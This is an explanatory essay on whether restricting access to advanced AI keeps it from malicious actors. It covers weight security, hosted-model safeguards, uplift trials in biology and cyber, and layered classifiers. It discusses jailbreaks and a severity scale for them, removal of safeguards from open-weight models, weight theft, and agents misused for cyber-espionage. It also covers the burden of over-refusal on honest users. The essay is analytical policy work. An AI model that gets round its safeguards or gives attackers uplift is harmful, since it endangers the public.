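# Can Regulating Access to Advanced AI Keep It from Malicious Actors?

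## What does restricting access to AI involve, and whom is it meant to stop?

Access restriction means any rule or technical measure that limits who can obtain or use an AI capability. Governments and AI companies use it to keep the most capable systems away from malicious actors, meaning people, groups or states that intend to use AI to cause serious harm. Examples include export rules on computer chips, identity checks on users, filters that block dangerous questions, and security around the servers where a company stores its models. Any of these measures can have leaks, which are ways for someone it excludes to get the capability anyway.

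Access is a concern because honest and dishonest users can use the same general-purpose model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, lists fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons among the malicious uses of AI. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

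### Weights, hosting and safeguards

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Weights are far more expensive to produce than to use. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. The figures are old, but the gap between them explains why so much of the argument about access concerns the weights. A thief who obtains them does not have to gather data, do the research or pay for training. The thief still has to find computing power to run the model and work out its structure, which the weights themselves may reveal.

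A developer can let people use a model without handing over its weights. A hosted model, also called a closed model, runs on computers that its developer controls. Users reach it over the internet, through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run and alter the model. Bengio and colleagues describe seven grades of access, from models that no outsider can use, through hosted models that customers may fine-tune (train further on their own data), to releases that also include the training code and data. Once weights are published, nobody can recall them. Deleting them from a website deters many casual users, but the copies on private machines remain.

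Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests. They may also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block any they classify as dangerous, and they may monitor accounts for signs of abuse. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Someone who has the model's weights hardly needs a jailbreak, because they can turn off the classifiers and fine-tune the model to stop refusing, without the developer monitoring them.

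Hosting a model does not completely protect its abilities, because training another model on its outputs can transfer some of them. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller and cheaper models.

### Structured access

The main theory of how to control a hosted model predates ChatGPT. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) described an arrangement where the developer builds "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". The arrangement must prevent harmful use, whether the harm is intended or not, and stop users from escaping that control by modifying or reproducing the system.

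Shevlane calls measures of the first kind use controls. Some are built into the software, and others are part of the procedure for granting access. A developer who does not want a language model used to diagnose patients could remove medical text from its training data, or vet customers and turn away those who plan to use it that way. Modification and reproduction controls protect the use controls. Without that protection, a user could retrain the model to recover the missing ability, or pass a copy to someone the developer had turned away.

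The argument for hosting starts from the fact that a model's weights are both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which they can use on the right computer. Under structured access, which Shevlane compares to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building, the user gets the tool but never the information needed to rebuild it. Releasing only part of the information is a poor substitute, because users will have either too little to run the model or enough to do anything with it. Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text, but held back the last piece of code needed to generate replies. Users could get no text from it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model.

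A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can set rules for each kind of use, monitor whether customers follow them, cap the number of queries and close accounts. It can also withdraw or narrow the model after discovering that it does damage. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* connects this ability to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they become apparent. Researchers have tried to build comparable protection into models that run on the user's own machine, for example by encrypting the weights or making them so sensitive that any alteration ruins the model's performance. Shevlane considers this difficult because the user owns the hardware.

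An obvious objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in companies that also profit from selling access. Shevlane replies that governments could set the standards, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors. He also disputes that publishing a model spreads power, because each user gains the freedom to use it as they like but no say over how anyone else uses it. His reply seems right, but it only helps if a public body does set the standards.

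### Where access can be restricted

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, divide decisions about access into which part of the model to offer, what people may do with it, and which group may do it. A company might let the public ask questions, let an outside auditor fine-tune the model, and let a handful of employees handle the weights. In practice, there are five points at which someone can refuse access, and different organisations control them.

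**Chips.** Training a leading model takes large numbers of specialised processors. RAND estimated that GPT-4 took thousands of processor-years. Chip makers decide what to sell and cloud companies decide whom to rent computing power to, but governments can override both, most visibly through export controls. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so restricting access to chips mainly limits who can build a frontier model. It does much less to stop someone from using an existing model, unless they want to run it on a large scale.

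The developer decides whether to publish a model's **weights** and how well to guard them. Governments have less control. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, notes that official bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised limits on open-weight release as one of the strongest safeguards, yet no clear mechanism exists for imposing them. Guarding the weights also doesn't protect the know-how used to train the model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that training techniques are found in code, documents and researchers' memories, and that a brief conversation can be enough to pass one on. A rival who learns these techniques still has to pay for training, but pays less.

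Developers have the most room to restrict access when they host the model themselves. When OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, it sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, those it banned (such as spam) and those it would judge case by case. Companies that build products on a hosted model can add their own limits, such as a tutoring program that answers only questions about mathematics.

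**Particular abilities.** A developer can open most of a model to everyone but restrict one of its abilities. Google did so with an image-analysis service whose facial recognition worked only on a set list of celebrities. A developer can also put a sensitive ability into a separate product, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and patching software flaws that has stricter guardrails against misuse (Johnson, November 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the only measure of this type that remains partly effective after a developer publishes the weights. According to Bengio and colleagues, it can be ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities.

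Developers can restrict access according to who the user is, by requiring registration, checking identity documents, or vetting an organisation and its purposes. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes tying these demands to capability. People could still use deliberately limited educational systems anonymously, users of stronger research systems would register and identify themselves, and only vetted organisations could use frontier systems. This is partly so that worry about the strongest systems does not lead to weak ones being locked down. A trusted access programme applies the same idea to a single product line by giving vetted users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. Anthropic, for example, held its Claude Mythos model back from public release because of its cyber capabilities. Governments can also take over the choice of users. The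 Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" programme through which companies get the most advanced models before the public does.

### Whom the restrictions are meant to stop

All five points of control are meant to stop people. They do not address a model that causes harm on its own, a danger that *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) treats as a new class of threat.

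Malicious actors differ greatly in capability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse a scale that RAND devised for attacks on AI companies. It grades operations rather than the actors behind them, so one government can appear at several levels.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
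| 2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations; also disgruntled insiders, who have less money but start inside |
| 4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
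| 5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Ranking actors on a single scale of capability can hide important differences. A small cell of extremists, for example, may be poor and badly equipped but include a trained biologist with months to spare. Zhang therefore scores actors separately on technical skill, knowledge of the harmful subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers' own safety policies are often vaguer. Of the twelve that Zhang surveyed, Magic's describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power, while those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker in the biological or cyber domain.

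Restrictions on hosted models look most promising against the lone novice. He relies on a service that someone else runs, so refusals, classifiers and identity checks can all block him, and he has no realistic means of stealing the weights. He may also get the most uplift, meaning the additional harm someone can do with a model compared with the other means available to him, because he lacks expertise that a model could supply. Zhang cites a trial from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading models completed biosecurity knowledge tasks about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search. The trial tested knowledge and did not measure how much the models would help a novice with laboratory work. According to Google DeepMind's safety policy, which Zhang quotes, the low- and medium-resourced actors who would gain most from a model's help with such weapons are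 unlikely to be capable of a serious attempt at theft. The greater danger is that they will use a jailbreak someone else has found, or an open-weight model whose safeguards someone else has removed. Chip controls hardly affect the novice, because he doesn't need to train a model.

A skilled criminal group has more ways to get around access restrictions. Its members can run and fine-tune an open-weight model themselves, spend months looking for jailbreaks, and presumably obtain false or stolen identities, so a registration requirement will not delay them for long. Terrorist organisations can fall into this class too; *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) cites a University of Cambridge report on how Boko Haram uses frontier AI. A developer's better tools against such groups are continuous monitoring, which can lead to the loss of their account just as an operation gets going, and vetting thorough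 enough to examine an organisation and its purposes as well as its documents. Theft by these groups also looks preventable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could protect even its diffuse know-how against organised cybercrime while still looking like an ordinary company.

State services can attack at every point, but sometimes they just use a hosted model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a group that was most likely Chinese and state-sponsored reportedly carried out cyber-espionage with agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) built on Anthropic's hosted model Claude. Monitoring can catch and end such use, but a state has alternatives that a criminal group lacks. It can pay to train its own model, so it is the only one of the three actors that chip controls could seriously hinder. It can also try to steal an existing model's weights.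 Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented weight theft as of December 2025, but they warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Security against states would probably require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting of staff and limits on researchers' travel, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that companies could do all of this without government help.

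Even so, a state's best teams are scarce. By RAND's definitions, the leading cyber powers can mount more than a hundred level 4 operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority operations at level 5. If a developer's defences hold at level 4, theft is still possible, but a hostile government must decide whether the model is worth one of its few level 5 operations.

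## Why restrict access if every control leaks?

The general case for restricting access is that a barrier some people can cross may still stop or delay others. The argument has four premises.

1. Some people want to do grave harm.
2. Capable AI gives them uplift.
3. Many of them would give up or fail if the AI were harder to get.
4. Publishing weights is irreversible, whereas a developer that begins with restricted access can widen it later.

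Developers and governments should restrict access to a capability when the harm this would prevent is greater than the benefit honest users would lose. Imperfect controls can meet this test, assuming that AI helps malicious people enough to matter and that obstacles put enough of them off.

There is little doubt that some people want to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) draws on a database of plots by non-state actors. In 387 chemical plots, someone apparently meant to release an agent, and in 214 of those someone used one. The figures are 23 out of 89 for biological plots and 3 out of 42 for radiological ones. Only 11 of these plots, all chemical, caused 100 or more casualties. Most people who tried to use such weapons fell far short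 of mass casualties, and the worry is that AI could supply some of the ability they lacked.

### Restriction and its alternatives

Restricting access is only one way to reduce misuse. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), places it at the start of what the paper calls the Misuse Chain. Someone first acquires the capabilities they need, which usually include more than AI. They then carry out the misuse, it causes harm, and society responds. People can intervene at each stage. For example, to deal with fake sexual images of real people, a company can stop its image model from producing them, a social media site can find and remove them, and a court can punish whoever made them.

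Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to intervene at the later stages, because whoever acts later knows more. A developer asked how to break into a network can't easily tell whether the question comes from a criminal or from the network's own security staff, whereas a court can look at what the person did with the answer. Restrictions on capabilities are blunter. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary for general readers, they consider such restrictions most justified when some or all of three conditions hold: the harm from misuse is especially serious, later measures do too little on their own, and the capability can be restricted without hindering much legitimate use.

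Their examples show how the conditions justify restriction for some dangers more than others. Two researchers found in 2021 that a drug-discovery model could list more than 40,000 toxic molecules within hours. Restricting access looks worthwhile here because society has few good defences against a chemical attack in progress, and legitimate researchers who need such predictions could apply for approval. The case for restricting access is much weaker for fraudulent emails tailored to their victims. These emails resemble ordinary marketing, so a filter on the model would interfere with honest business, and the recipient's software might catch them on arrival.

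The authors call the underlying problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Their formula multiplies a ratio that describes the capability by one that describes how well the restriction is aimed. In simplified form:

*harm prevented ÷ benefit lost = (total harm from misuse ÷ total benefit from use) × (share of harm removed ÷ share of benefit removed)*

A restriction does more good than harm if the harm it prevents is greater than the benefit it takes from honest users. Suppose misuse of a capability does 1% as much harm as legitimate use does good. A restriction that prevents half of that harm is worth having only if honest users lose less than 0.5% of the benefit. If misuse could kill thousands of people, the total harm may be so large that even a clumsy restriction is worth having.

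Anderljung and Hazell accept that some malicious actors could get around controls on toxin prediction by training their own models, but they still think it is worthwhile to reduce the number of people capable of causing harm. Some measures early in the chain also make later ones work better. For instance, a company that hosts a model can log its outputs, and police can use the log to trace an attacker.

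### Does AI give people uplift?

Researchers can test the second premise by giving some people AI and others only the internet, then comparing how well they do. Gupta and colleagues list two early trials with reassuring results, though both used models from 2023. In a RAND trial, 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without a language model, and the quality of their plans did not differ significantly. An OpenAI trial of 100 experts and students found at most mild uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise describes the evidence from controlled studies of this kind as limited.

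AI now has large effects on written work in biology. The fourfold gain in accuracy mentioned earlier comes from a trial in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI over two months, and 47 people with programming experience each worked only with it or only without it. Across eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 2.63 to 6.87 times. Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, but that comparison favors the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the participants were probably not getting all the help available.

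Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a similar result for laboratory instructions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with a group using only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices carry out laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks,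 as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial is stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one, because so few people finished that a small difference would have been hard to detect. Hong and colleagues estimated from pooled data that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, and the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot that Gupta and colleagues list with ten participants, also had results that favoured the AI group but was too small to be conclusive.

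One explanation for the result was tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and can't get from text. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) weakens this explanation. It re-examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. The original analysis of one task counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen suitable materials. By the new count, only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded, a success rate of 41% instead of 21%. The 29 may have been the more able participants, so 41% could be too high an estimate for everyone else. But models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and a repeat of the trial might well find more uplift. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further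 and warns against relying on lab inexperience for security, because the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

Gupta and colleagues, most of them Amazon researchers, asked 527 people with limited scientific training to write a full plan for a mass-casualty attack from the viewpoint of a fictional attacker. Some had only a search engine, some had an unreleased model from the start, and some used the search engine on the first day and the model on the second. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. The researchers counted uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the rating scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. Only radiological plans met that standard, and a repeat test found no material uplift in them after Amazon changed the model and its filters.

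These ratings are educated guesses about plans that nobody carried out. Scientific experts gave the AI-assisted biological plans an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, while specialists in terrorist and criminal operations gave them almost 20%. The threshold is also so high that a gain of a few percentage points would not count as material, although it could matter a great deal if the attack might kill thousands.

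Developers have become less confident that their newest models are harmless in this respect. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Three weeks later, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 the same way in that model's *System Card* (2026). These are a developer's judgements, and Anthropic describes the first as uncertain.

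The best human trial in cyber is already out of date because AI has improved since. From September 2025 to January 2026, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues set 157 participants security challenges on practice systems for UK AISI, giving a random half access to AI (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). Most estimates of uplift for completing a full sequence of challenges were statistically insignificant, and almost nobody finished the harder sequences with or without AI. On the easiest sequence, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical experience.

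In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, the same team (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then gave the challenges to AI agents from April 2026. The agents solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that required no knowledge of security. A novice who could install the software could therefore do what nearly all the assisted participants had failed to do a few months earlier. The practice systems had no defenders, so real targets would be harder.

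Skilled people may gain even more. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a three-day contest between 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not. Overall, teams with agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as teams without them. Among elite teams, those with agents completed up to 4.1 times as many. The teams were not randomly assigned to use agents, so those that did may have differed in other ways.

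The evidence therefore supports the uplift premise well for cyber and for written work in biology. The premise remains unproven for physical laboratory work, but the main evidence against a large effect there comes from models more than a year old.

### The search-engine objection

A common objection to restricting access is that dangerous information is already public. The argument is that anyone who can question a chatbot can also search the web, so a refusal doesn't keep that information from them.

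The trials test this claim because their control groups had the internet. Zhang and colleagues' participants did much worse without AI, which suggests that access to information isn't all that matters. With a search engine, users have to find the relevant pages, judge which are right, combine them and work out what went wrong when something fails. A model can do much of that work and explain the result at the user's level. The laboratory trial fits the claim better, since its internet group did just as well on the main measure.

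The objection is right that a restriction deserves credit only for preventing marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools make possible. Those tools now include other models. Before launching its model Beam, the company Reflection ran a small trial to compare how much Beam and Kimi K3, another AI model, helped novices. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that work done with Beam scored lower than work done with Kimi K3. If a trial that small is a reliable guide, withholding Beam would do little to stop a malicious novice who could use Kimi K3.

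### Would people give up?

The premise that many malicious actors would give up has less direct support, because the trials recruited people who had no wish to do harm. But the trials do show how much trouble refusals cause. In Aguirre and colleagues' trial, the model refused to answer questions from half the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up messages, which slowed them down. But in Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

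Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the opening questions of each sequence, apparently by giving them basic skills and the motivation to carry on. This finding favours the premise, because a would-be attacker who gets no such help may never make a serious attempt. An attacker who is already committed would presumably rephrase the question or try another model, so the effect of a refusal would depend on how good the other options are.

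### Five versions of the objection

People who say that every control leaks may have any of five objections in mind:

1. Every control that people make sometimes fails.
2. The most dangerous actors are the ones who get through.
3. Anyone can copy a model, so one leak is enough.
4. Restrictions burden honest users and concentrate power.
5. Controls create false security.

Every control sometimes fails, but that alone is not enough to decide whether a control is worth having. Counter-terrorism police miss some plots, and few people conclude that they should stop looking. A critic who says a leaky restriction isn't worth having must show that some achievable alternative would do better.

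In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), the economist Harold Demsetz objected to this mistake of comparing an imperfect existing arrangement with an ideal one, which he called the nirvana approach. He wanted economists to choose "between alternative real institutional arrangements". According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, he was criticizing Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that free markets would invest too little in research. Demsetz replied that a flaw in the market does not by itself justify government action, because governments have flaws too. By the same reasoning, finding a flaw in a regulation is not enough to justify removing it.

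Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) quotes the three fallacies that Demsetz thought this habit encouraged, and all three appear in the argument about AI. Someone who infers that open access must work better because restriction works badly commits the "grass is always greener" fallacy. Someone who counts the leaks in a restriction but not the attacks that open access would make easier commits the "free lunch" fallacy. Supporters of restriction commit the third, "people could be different," when they assume that regulators will be impartial and companies will never misconfigure a filter.

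Even Demsetz found the rule hard to follow. Cole (2013) considers Demsetz's earlier work on property rights a perfect example of the nirvana approach (*Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*). For AI, a fair comparison would compare restriction as companies and governments actually practise it with open release as it would actually happen, or with later measures in the Misuse Chain, such as screening orders for dangerous materials. The other four objections can contribute to such a comparison, but each needs further facts to succeed.

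### What the other objections need

**The most dangerous actors get through.** *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that uplift to experts matters more than uplift to novices and will come sooner. If experts can also evade restrictions, the restrictions may stop only the people who pose the least danger.

Evasion defeats the case for restriction only if nearly all the expected harm comes from people who can get round the controls and who also gain a lot from AI. Those two traits tend not to go together. Gupta and colleagues left experts out of their trial partly because experts can plan an attack without a model. A group with its own scientists, programmers and computing power is best placed to get round a restriction, but it also has the most alternatives to AI. A trained biologist acting alone may have much to gain from AI but no particular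 skill at jailbreaking, so restriction could work on that person.

The objection that every control leaks is most convincing when applied to states and well-funded groups. Even if restrictions don't stop them, stopping everyone else can still be worthwhile, unless everyone else would do negligible harm by comparison or the restrictions also weaken the people defending against the strongest attackers.

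The objection that one leak is enough to defeat access controls is strong when a model's weights leak. One thief or careless employee could put a copy online, and the developer's safeguards would then protect nobody from it. The objection is much weaker for a jailbreak of a hosted model, because the developer can still fix the vulnerability, although other people may use the jailbreak in the meantime.

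The objection holds if a leak is likely to happen soon, the copy reaches malicious actors who can run it, and the model is still dangerous when they do. A leak after two years may be less useful to an attacker than one after two weeks, because defenders have had more time to prepare. The ease of copying weights also makes publishing them irreversible, which is a reason to guard them until a leak occurs.

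Restricting access to a tool may not be enough if others can recreate it. UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can reconstruct specialised biology tools from the limited information the tools' developers publish. The institute expects agents to get better at this. If they do, developers who want to restrict such a tool may also have to withhold its description.

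**Restriction burdens honest users and concentrates power.** This objection applies even when restriction works. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while keeping its restrictions on sensitive fields such as virology and toxicology. If most of the requests it stopped blocking were harmless, the earlier safeguards had placed a heavy burden on honest biologists for very little protection. The episode also shows that a developer can reduce this burden without abandoning the restriction.

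Restricting access has drawbacks beyond users' lost time. Anderljung and Hazell warn that academics with less access to leading models will be less able to examine the models' flaws. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, considers misuse less dangerous than the concentration of power in the few organisations that keep full access. The objection to a restriction succeeds only if these drawbacks outweigh the harm it prevents, even after less drastic remedies such as better filters or access for vetted researchers. Critics concerned about concentrated power must also show that restriction causes it. Only a few organisations can afford to train the largest models or run them at large scale, and publishing weights would only partly change that.

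**False security.** A control can do harm if people trust it too much. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it downgraded its own assessment from February (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). A company that believed its filters were running had less reason to look for misuse in those conversations.

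That is evidence of misplaced confidence, but the objection also requires that people dropped or neglected another precaution because they trusted the control, and that this precaution was worth more than the control. This could happen in biology if governments treated chatbot refusals as a substitute for checks on who buys dangerous materials. Anderljung and Hazell think such physical controls probably matter more than AI controls for preventing chemical weapons. But removing the AI safeguards would not necessarily make anyone more careful. Jia and colleagues' warning is about lab inexperience, a barrier that no regulator created, and biosecurity professionals may be relying too heavily on that as well.

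## How well do safeguards on hosted models work?

Experts now need hours or days to get past the best safeguards on hosted models, up from a few minutes. The safeguards still fail against enough effort, and making them stricter blocks more legitimate users. Developers have tried to ease this tradeoff by combining several kinds of safeguards and relaxing some for vetted users.

### One model at two levels of access

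On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products: Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners. The two have identical weights, as Anthropic explains in the models' system card (a developer's published account of a model's abilities and risks), and differ only in their safeguards.

Mythos 5 is much more capable in cybersecurity than Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. In a test of turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, with some of the browser's defences removed, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a request for this kind of work, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The public therefore gets roughly Opus 4.8's hacking ability, along with Fable 5's ability in most other fields.

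The first of several safeguards on a request to Fable 5 is the model's own training. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests, and this works well on people who ask plainly. Without outside filters, Mythos 5 avoided giving harmful help in 97% of its responses to harmful requests across 16 policy areas. It refused only 0.03% of requests that were sensitive but legitimate. But the model has only the user's words to go on, so someone can mislead it by inventing a respectable purpose or splitting a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions. Training helps somewhat against splitting. In one test, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one by one, and Mythos 5 refused the later requests because of what its earlier answers already added up to.

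Two classifiers then check the conversation. The first is a probe, a small detector that reads the numbers the hosted model computes as it processes text. It screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to the second, a separate language model trained to recognise cyber misuse. The two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic trained the second classifier on harmful exchanges, versions altered to resemble jailbreaks, and attacks from automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the hosted model works as an agent, because those make widespread abuse possible.

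An attack can make some progress before the classifiers stop it. In a test that asked the model to attack Chrome's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but after an average of 27 turns. Once they block a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 takes over. False alarms therefore do less harm, since an honest user gets a weaker answer instead of none.

Account monitoring can catch some of what the filters miss. Anthropic keeps traffic with both models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar set of layers. OpenAI trains its models to refuse, runs classifiers that can interrupt an answer, and looks for unsafe patterns across conversations. It reasons that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need tailored help over many steps, so frequent refusals and account bans would hinder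 them even if a few answers got through.

Finally, identity checks determine which safeguards apply. An ordinary customer gets Fable 5, while an organisation that Anthropic has vetted may get Mythos 5.

### The safety margin

Requests about hacking or biology range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, and a classifier needs a boundary somewhere in between. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately puts the boundary on the harmless side, so its classifiers also block some requests that are probably innocent. It calls this zone the safety margin. With this margin, a classifier that slightly underestimates how dangerous a request is will probably still block it. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users.

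A wider margin blocks many more honest requests because honest users far outnumber attackers. Suppose that 100 of every million cybersecurity requests are malicious, and that a classifier blocks 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It will block 90 malicious requests and about 10,000 honest ones. If a wider margin raises those rates to 99% and 5%, the classifier will block nine more malicious requests and about 40,000 more honest ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm those nine requests could cause.

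At launch, Fable 5's margin in biology covered almost the whole subject. Anthropic chose this so that people could use the model for other work without waiting weeks or months for a more precise classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company achieved the 85% cut in blocked biology requests mentioned earlier. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate permitted from restricted content, to describe harmless uses in detail. They consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. People with questions about symptoms or laboratory results should now trigger it far less often.

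Changing how strict a classifier is can reduce either the number of harmless requests it blocks or the number of harmful ones it misses, but at the expense of increasing the other. A classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones can reduce both errors, and Anthropic's new classifier appears to do this somewhat. Anthropic checked that it still generally catches harmful and dual-use research (research with both beneficial and dangerous applications), but published no figure for how much it misses.

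OpenAI accepted a similar burden on honest users in July 2026. Its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three related models, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as the safeguards on its previous models. Much of that activity may be innocent, so OpenAI may not be stopping ten times as many attacks. Users can retry blocked requests on a less capable model.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

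Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by how far past a model's safeguards they get. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside the safety margin, or sometimes to an ambiguous one, but not to the requests the developer most wants to block. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of dangerous help. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour.

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because serious attacks take many steps. According to OpenAI, meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attack would take more effort and the model would do the work less well.

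In an early OpenAI test, safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that testers used when attempting tasks related to novel biological threats. If every attempt had an independent 6.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who needed ten answers would have to make about 150 attempts. The safeguards would block more than 140 of them, creating many chances to detect the attacker through account monitoring. With a universal jailbreak, the attempts are no longer independent, because the method that gets one prompt through will probably work for the rest.

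The industry has no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is, so developers have no common standard for deciding which ones to fix first, and governments have none for deciding when to intervene. In June 2026, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Two of its four criteria describe what the attacker gains, and the other two describe how quickly the jailbreak could lead to real attacks.

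| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The jailbreak could significantly speed up even experts |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
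| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

On this scale, the bypass that Amazon researchers reported in June 2026 would score low for capability gain, because Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same software flaws. A jailbreak's score for capability gain falls when other models offer the same ability, and its score for discoverability rises when someone posts the method online.

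Anthropic plans to begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. Its first proposal gave no formula for combining the four scores. A developer also has an incentive to rate jailbreaks of its own model as minor, so the scale would be more credible if outsiders did the scoring.

### When the right answer depends on who asks

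Even a very accurate classifier can't settle every case, because a medical researcher and someone planning an attack could ask for the same help in the same words. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from work in which scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

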